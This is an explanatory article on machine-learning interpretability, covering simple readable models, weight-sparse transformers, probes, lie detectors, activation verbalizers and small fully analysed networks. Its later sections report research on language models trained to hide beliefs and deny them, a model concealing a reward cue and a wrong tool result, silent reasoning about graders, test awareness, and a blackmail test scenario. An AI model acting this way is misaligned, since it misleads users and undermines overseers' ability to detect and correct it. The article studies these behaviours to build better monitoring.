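A large Rashomon set makes it likely that at least one good model is simple. Imagine every possible model as a point on a sheet of paper, with similar models close together and the simple models at the corners of a grid. If the good models fill a disc as wide as the diagonal of a grid square, the disc must contain a corner wherever it lies, while a tiny disc could easily miss them all. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) formalizes this argument and shows that, under suitable assumptions, a large Rashomon set guarantees that simpler accurate models exist.

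*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives another reason to expect large sets of models that perform about equally well. When chance strongly affects outcomes, as it does with re-arrest, a complex model can easily fit accidents in the training data. Analysts therefore restrict themselves to simpler types of model, and a larger share of those perform about equally well.

Rudin told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that the data for loans, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support complex models, and that simple ones will do as well "under very general conditions". Some cases fall outside those conditions, which require enough noise and a simpler type of model that can approximate the complex type well (*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, 2025). *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*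 (2024) notes that it is easy to construct data with a very small Rashomon set. It adds that imitating an existing opaque model is harder than training a simple one from scratch, because many models fit noisy real outcomes about equally well, but an imitation has to match one particular model's outputs, including its arbitrary details.

Rudin also told Scallan about predicting failures in New York's power grid. An opaque model recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to simple models, engineers could read them and point out errors in the data, and the simple models became more accurate than the opaque ones. Rudin's 2018 paper reports that the algorithms had differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, so most of the gain came from correcting the data. Benchmarks don't measure this advantage because they keep the data fixed.

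### Accuracy, length and raw data

Recent benchmarks mostly support Rudin on tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, such as age or income. The usual opaque alternatives are boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they generally outperform deep neural networks on such data. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an additive model called an explainable boosting machine (EBM) ranked ahead of XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, at predicting numbers. But the researchers used a large opaque model to choose which pairs of inputs the EBM should combine.

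A model with a readable form can still be too long to read. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets. The EBM was as accurate as the boosted trees, with an average AUC of 0.919, but averaged 3,273 components. The paper's own compact models had roughly 100 to 140 and trailed the most accurate methods by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points of AUC. Even 100 components is far more than the seven or so items that Rudin says people can handle at once. Methods that explicitly keep the model small also take much longer to train, according to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tests 16 readable methods on 216 datasets.

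Rudin argues that even a long model can give each person a short reason for its decision. A bank might refuse a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, such as "at least four bad past trades". A refused applicant needs to see only one condition that applies. But an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats everyone still has to examine every condition.

Images and text are harder because a single pixel or word means little on its own. For images, Rudin's group built classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, the network adds up how closely the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. But ordinary network layers still calculate the resemblance, so a reader can see which throat the network matched, but not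 why it scored the two as similar.

Readable models also don't help an organisation that is committed to an existing opaque system, as *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out. They are hard to sell, too. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted in Guillaud's *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (2026), remarks that nobody will pay for a few conditions that people can apply in their heads. Rudin has proposed banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists.

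### Language models with most weights set to zero

Nobody has built a rule list or additive model that can hold a conversation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models themselves easier to read. A transformer is the standard type of network for language. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has many connections.

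The researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, another program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part was frozen at its average activation. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing just the circuit from the full network severely damaged the network's performance on the task.

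The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

A circuit for closing lists led to a more demanding test. In Python, square brackets enclose a list, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but in 40 tokens they average only 0.05, less than the 0.1 for one bracket in 10 tokens. The researchers therefore predicted that the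 model would close too few brackets in long nested lists. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence that the explanation is faithful than the circuit's performance with everything else frozen, because the test used the unaltered model.

The evidence covers only a few simple behaviours. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, then analysed them by hand, spending about a day on each. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

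In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

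Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark. They suggest using this method to study narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, in larger models.

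Research in 2026 has extended the work without removing its main limits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) argues that even single weights in such models appear interpretable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) treats such models as a controlled testbed for interpretability methods. The post *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises the worry that a readable circuit might not match what the full model does. Gao and colleagues had warned that freezing activations at their averages is an imperfect test of whether the two match. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, training still takes much more computation than usual, and it remains difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. By comparison, Llama 3.1 405B has thousands of times as many nonzero weights.

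## Probes, and accounts in words of what a model is computing

Nobody has managed to train the most capable language models in a readable form, so researchers have to study a model's activations as they are to learn what it is computing. The activation for a token at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that extracts one piece of information from this list, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Other methods turn the list into words or whole sentences, and many models also write out their reasoning.

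### A linear probe worked by hand

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on many inputs, records the activations at one layer and labels each of them with the right answer. A program then finds a direction that separates the labels and uses it to score new activations. Suppose that a layer has only two neurons and that four sentences produce these activations:

| Sentence | Activation | Past tense? |
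|---|---|---|
| A | (2.5, 0) | Yes |
| B | (1.5, 2) | Yes |
| C | (0, 0) | No |
| D | (0, 2) | No |

The past-tense sentences average (2, 1) and the others average (0, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, 0), so

score = 2 × first number + 0 × second number

The two averages score 4 and 0, and the threshold is halfway between them, at 2. A new sentence with the activation (1.5, 3) scores 3, so the probe labels it as past tense. The activation's second number is higher than any in the examples, but it doesn't affect the score because that neuron had the same average for both kinds of sentence.

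*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) calls this a mass-mean probe. Another common type, logistic regression, finds the direction by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce errors on the labelled examples. Both types compute a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose we add a third neuron to the textbook's network, h3 = max(0, x1), and give it a weight of zero in the output. A probe can read x1 perfectly from h3, but ablating h3 does not change the output. Another probe can read from h2 whether both inputs are on, and ablating h2 does change the output. The two probes are equally accurate, so we need the ablations to tell which neuron affects the output.

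A linear probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or may be in a form that a weighted sum can't use. For example, no weighted sum of x1 and x2 with a threshold can pick out the cases in which exactly one input is on, although x1 and x2 completely determine the answer. One layer later, the weighted sum h1 − 2·h2 picks out these cases.

### Control tasks

Sometimes a probe is accurate because of what it has memorised. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that simply learns to label "walk" as a verb. It would usually be right even if the activations contained nothing about the word's role in the sentence.

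Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. A researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, relabels the whole text to match, and trains the same type of probe on the new labels. "Walk" might now be an adjective wherever it occurs. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe that predicts them well must be good at memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the resulting measure:

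selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task, while another scores 95% and 65%. The second probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 30 percentage points instead of 5, which makes it better evidence that the activations contain grammatical information. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the activations. In their part-of-speech tests, linear probes were more selective than small multilayer networks of similar accuracy.

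Later researchers doubted that control tasks cleanly isolate the probe's contribution. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for such a task therefore only memorises labels, which makes the task too unlike language for a fair comparison.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts information by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier. Other tests in the paper suggested that the method itself learned little, yet it scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. One explanation is that activations record which word the model is processing, and in a control task the word determines the label. A high control score may then partly reflect information in the activations rather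 than what the method learned.

Control tasks are still a useful warning against powerful probes, but they address only memorisation. They can't show that the model uses the information a probe finds, or that the probe has found the intended property rather than something correlated with it. The second problem has been especially serious for probes meant to detect lies.

### Probes for lies

Under a common definition, a model lies if it states something it believes to be false. Belief is hard to define for a language model, so researchers often use the answer the model gives when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie as a stand-in. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the standard data for training probes consist of the same statement produced under an honest instruction and a deceptive one. A probe trained on such pairs might detect lying, but it might equally detect the instruction.

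Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then tested whether such probes work on models that lie because of their training rather than a prompt. They trained 13 models to have hidden behaviours. One type, for example, assumed that the user was a woman. It used the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed that it held the hidden belief.

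Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but scored 0.52 on models trained to lie. A second probe uses the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" to the question "did you lie?", and its median fell from 0.81 on the prompted models to 0.65 on the trained ones. The thresholds account for part of these drops, since both probes still ranked lies above honest answers about 75% of the time. However, an auditor examining a new model has no labelled lies to set a better threshold.

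For the second probe, training seems to have caused the drop. When the researchers used a prompt instead of training to make the model keep the same gender secret, that probe scored 0.85. The first probe scored close to chance even with the prompt, so it did not generalise to this kind of lie at all.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) investigated what earlier probes had been detecting instead of lies. They had three models answer factual questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its normal role as an assistant. This definition is suitable for catching false statements, but an actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying in the everyday sense.

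At first the false answers all followed a prompt that set up a character, and the true ones followed the normal assistant prompt. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the prompt. The researchers removed this clue by placing both kinds of answer after the same character prompt. In another test, they asked for the answer to a sum to be written in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in the wrong type of brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. A probe that detects whether the model has followed instructions would label the correct answer false and the wrong answer true.

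The table gives AUC scores for probes on Llama 3.3 70B. AUC, also used in the pneumonia study, is here the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. A score near 0 means that the probe nearly always ranks the false answer higher.

| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
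| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple statements, plus cases where the instruction demands a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising, since they chose the training data to separate truth from obedience. Its result with the same character prompt is more informative, because its training data contained no role-play. But they also found that in another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar ones, yet scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. Something else must have caused those errors, and nobody has a complete list of possible causes to rule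 out.

*The Geometry of Lies* cites evidence that deception probes have responded to negation, the probability of the text, its style, and scenarios that merely involve deception. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly when a model gave a false answer to please the user or because the user had asked it to act dishonestly.

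More varied training data may help a great deal. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used 163,016 transcripts and a probe that is itself a small transformer. The probe distinguished a model's lie about its hidden goal from the same denial made honestly by another model, with an AUC of 0.995.

### The Jacobian lens

A researcher has to decide in advance what a probe should detect. The Jacobian lens instead produces a ranked list of words for any activation, without labelled examples. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. The lens measures which words an activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later.

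Suppose we change an activation at a middle layer very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer's activations, both for the current token and for later ones. A table of derivatives called a Jacobian matrix records how strongly each number in the middle layer affects each number in the final layer. The matrix for a single prompt would mix the activation's general tendencies with its particular use in that prompt, so the researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts and many pairs of positions in the text:

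J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′)/∂h(middle layer, position t), for t′ at or after t

For example, suppose that raising one number by 0.1 raises a number in the final layer by 0.3 in one context and 0.1 in another. The derivatives are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. To read an activation h, a program multiplies it by J and then by W, the weights with which the model normally turns its final activations into scores for tokens. Apart from some rescaling, this gives

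word scores = W × J × h

Each row of W × J is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one token. An activation that points strongly in the "spider" direction would, on average over many contexts, make the model more likely to produce "spider" at some point, though not necessarily in the current context. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J, so it assumes that every layer represents words in the same way. The two methods agree in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens gives readable results earlier in the network.

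The researchers mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. In Claude Opus 4.5, the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 produced 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

Such lists are only suggestive, because the lens could be showing by-products of the calculation. To test this, the researchers swapped concepts. If an activation has a strength of 5 in the "spider" direction and 1 in the "ant" direction, the swap changes these to 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

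Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identified the animal before using it to find the number. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

Another experiment tested whether different calculations use the same direction. The prompts asked for the capital of France, the language most people speak there, and its continent. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction in the same way each time led the model to give China's capital, language and continent. The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four types of question for each. The swaps made the expected answer the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly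 for number words, perhaps because the model doesn't represent small numbers in the directions of their tokens.

The lens captures only a small part of what the model represents about a concept. The researchers recorded the model's activation just before it responded to "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The combination of 16 lens directions that came closest to the result accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance. Yet this small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one test, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the part inside the lens directions for another item's put that other item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when the rest was swapped.

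In a similar test that used probes directly, the researchers built a probe for the unstated step in 90 two-step questions by subtracting averages, much as in the past-tense example. Lens directions typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance in the probe's direction. Swapping along that part alone changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the rest. So most of a probe's direction can be information that correlates with a concept but has little influence on the answer.

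A concept that the lens shows clearly may play no part in a particular task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally clearly in all these tasks. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent walk-through that reproduces a small example on an open model, suggests that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact and that the swap disrupts only one of them.

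Anthropic's researchers compare the lens directions to a "global workspace", a term from a theory of how the brain makes information widely available. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), illustrates the comparison with the difference between a plan someone can describe and the automatic adjustments that maintain their posture. The experiments support a comparison of functions, and the researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

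The lens also has practical limits. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in text that a model processes) appears as two separate words. Seeing "spider", "legs" and "eight" together doesn't show how the model relates them. The lists for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers can't make sense of some later ones. They recommend the lens for finding responses that deserve a closer look, but don't claim that it would reveal every harmful plan.

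### Translating activations into sentences

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activation as input and describes it in sentences. Its output is much easier to read than a list of words, but researchers need a way to train it without already knowing what each activation means.

One solution is to train verbalizers on activations for which researchers know part of the answer. If a prompt has told a model to write about quantum mechanics, a verbalizer can learn to answer questions about that topic from the activation alone. Researchers call such verbalizers activation oracles. This method limits training to cases with known answers, and the questions can invite guesses. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that rewording a question could shift their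 oracles' scores by 10%. When they asked an oracle to explain a model's answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder, needs no known answers. It consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Anthropic calls this a "round trip".

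Training repeats a few steps. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into a list of numbers. The training program compares every list with the original and adds up the squared differences. It then adjusts the verbalizer to make descriptions with small errors more likely, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

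score = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions)/(average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 4 and the reconstructions have an average error of 1, the score is 0.75. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can get a good score without being readable. In early experiments, some descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers kept the descriptions readable by first training both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This training may also have biased the descriptions towards accounts that another language model would be likely to give.

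The descriptions can still lead to discoveries that people can check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

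Interventions provide other evidence. When the model had to rhyme with "grab it", the description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time and some results were odd.

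The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements about a text's general theme were more often true than statements about names or quotations, and a statement was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions for nearby tokens. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers could check these statements against the text, but they had no similar way to check statements about the model's plans or suspicions, so they don't know how often those are wrong.

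This problem arises partly because the verbalizer is as opaque as the model it describes. With a linear probe, anyone can see how much each number in the activation contributed to the score, but nobody can tell which part of the activation led a verbalizer to produce a particular sentence. A verbalizer also has the knowledge and skill of a large language model, so it may add a plausible conclusion that the original model never reached.

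In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction can't prove a description correct, because a text can identify an activation without describing it accurately. If a verbalizer wrote about whales whenever the activation concerned tax, and the reconstructor learned to treat whales as a sign of tax, the reconstructions could be perfect even though every description was false.

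Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on exact wording. But a code that uses false statements could survive these changes, because a false statement about whales is still about whales in French. Removing true statements harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, which is some evidence against such a code, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false statements.

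*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each statement separately, by whether it is true of the activation and based on it. This is a better test than scoring the whole description, but the paper sets aside whether the statement describes what the model goes on to compute. A description could pass without faithfully explaining the model's output. As with a probe, someone would have to intervene on the model to find out whether the information affected the output.

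Another objection is that a verbalizer might just reconstruct the text the model has been processing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with 12 models that had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Verbalizers trained on the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. They couldn't have copied it from the text, though they might have guessed it from the hints.

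Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, made such guessing harder. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the model with the secret, which should remove much of what both models get from the same text, and had a verbalizer describe the difference. It recovered the secret word for most of the models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead tests whether a verbalizer can reveal facts such as the native language of the writer of an English essay. The dataset records the answer, so even a confident guess can be marked wrong.

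### The model's own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without special tools. But training shapes this text too, and a model may learn to produce convincing reasoning that leaves out what determined the answer. Šekrst and Geld see the same problem here as with verbalizers: people treat text that a model was trained to produce alongside a process as a report on that process. They also cite psychological evidence that people's accounts of their own thinking can differ from what drove it.

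Researchers can test for omissions by adding a clue that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. It always gave one until they added to its instructions a line of code implying a reward for even numbers. It then nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the verbalizer's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and added the resulting change to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers more often.

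This is good evidence that a clue can affect an answer without appearing in the response. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the effect depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The response was also little more than a number, so leaving out the clue was less misleading than giving a false reason would have been.

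In a more realistic case, a user asked the model to do a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned a different result. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the sum before using the tool, and a separate analysis of the model's features supported this. The user would have received the right answer but been misled about where it came from. Anthropic also found signs that Claude Mythos Preview reasoned about how a grader would judge its work without saying so.

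Verbalizers may also detect signs of test awareness that don't appear in a model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took responses from 16 standard tests and had the verbalizer describe 50 random tokens in each. They counted a response as showing awareness of a test if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned one. More than 5% of responses showed awareness in 10 of the 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model's own output never mentioned a test. The rate was 4% in real coding sessions, where both of the flagged conversations were in fact about designing tests.

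In one test, which gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test more often than the verbalizer's descriptions did. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a random sample of 50 tokens could easily have missed the relevant passage. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to that passage didn't mention a test. The researchers recommend using the verbalizer's results to compare tests, not as the probability that the model believes it is in one. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic generally lowered the measured awareness of being tested, as one would expect if the measure tracks something real.

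Reading a model's written reasoning also worked well in Cooney and colleagues' comparison of lie detectors. Another language model, which read the reasoning as well as the answers, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the models trained to lie, far above the probes' 0.52 and 0.65. But these models reasoned openly about what they were hiding. In one example, the model wrote that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this. Since the researchers had excluded cases without such statements, the comparison favoured a detector that reads them. It doesn't show how well the detector would work on a model that doesn't reveal its intentions in its reasoning.

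To check that the reasoning wasn't just a memorised script, the researchers gave the models new tasks that called for the hidden belief without asking about it, such as translations that depend on the user's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the belief 78% of the time.

There is some evidence that models use the steps they write down. Anthropic's workspace researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions from each activation across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. This made the model much worse at solving school mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately, but had a much smaller effect when it could write out its working. The written steps seem to have replaced some of the calculation that would otherwise have happened in the activations. The written reasoning may still be incomplete, and Hollinsworth and colleagues note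 that models are becoming more capable without writing out their reasoning.

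## Small systems whose workings can be checked in full

Researchers can rarely check whether an explanation of a large language model is correct, because nobody fully understands how such a model works. They can check explanations of a system that engineers designed and documented, or of a network small enough to examine completely.

### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped all 3,510 of its transistors, which act as switches, so a computer could simulate every one. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the transistors as if they were neurons.

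Engineers already have a good explanation of this chip. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, often by sending numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The question was whether someone using standard neuroscience methods would get closer to this explanation.

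One method was to disable transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to some games but not others. Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that isn't specific to Donkey Kong, but a researcher might conclude from these results that some transistors are.

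The other methods had similar problems:

| Method | Finding | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | There are several types | There is only one physical type |
| Compare activity with screen brightness | Some transistors respond strongly to brightness | The examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Regions have rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
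| Predict one region's activity from another's past | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results | This is true, but in Pitfall the method missed the reverse effect |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns match the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording had complete data and could intervene on anything, so more data would not have helped. Several of their findings were true, but none revealed the cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions. The test was also hard because starting a game uses many functions at once. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They add that a correct hypothesis about the chip's structure would have been fairly easy to test.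 Later work on small neural networks has had both advantages.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. In modular addition, the count returns to zero after a fixed number of steps, much like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7.

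The network turns each number into an angle. For modulo 7, a full circle has seven steps of about 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. They add up to 462.9°, which is the same direction as 102.9°, or two steps, so 5 + 4 gives 2. This works because angles return to the start after a full circle, just as numbers modulo 7 return to 0 after 6.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

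cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

Here cos A is −0.22, sin A is −0.97, cos B is −0.90 and sin B is −0.43. The formulas give −0.22 for cos(A + B) and 0.97 for sin(A + B), which are the coordinates of the point at 102.9°.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here p is 7, and k is a whole number called the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to 6 wrap around the circle. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 7. These are the scores for a = 5 and b = 4:

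| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours, and adding a second frequency widens the gap to 1.60. The need for extra frequencies is greater modulo 113, because the right answer's neighbours score 0.998 at k = 1. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

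Evidence for this account comes from several parts of the network. Only six frequencies are strong in the weights that convert input numbers into activations, and the later layers use five of them. The weights that convert the neurons' activations into scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Subtracting these patterns leaves a remainder less than 0.55% of the size of the original weights.

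The activations also fit the explanation. When Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' activations onto the ten corresponding directions, they found the cosines and sines of the summed angles, which explained 93% to 98% of the variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency.

Such patterns could still be by-products, like the rhythms in the chip, so the researchers altered parts of the computation and measured the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the network's error, while keeping only those five reduced the error by 70%. When the researchers replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the error rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing the ten directions from the activations made the network perform worse than guessing.

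The explanation also revealed progress during training that did not show in the network's answers. The network saw only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them, but it got most other pairs wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. When Nanda and colleagues measured the error using only the five frequencies, it began to fall well before the jump. The network had been building the rotation method for thousands of passes while its test results barely moved, and the jump came as it shed the memorised answers.

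This explanation is about as complete as explanations of trained networks get, though its formulas account for only 95% of the variance in the scores. It took a lot of manual work, on a task whose mathematics people already understood. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method in a recurrent network, a different type that processes its inputs one after another.

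### The clock and the pizza

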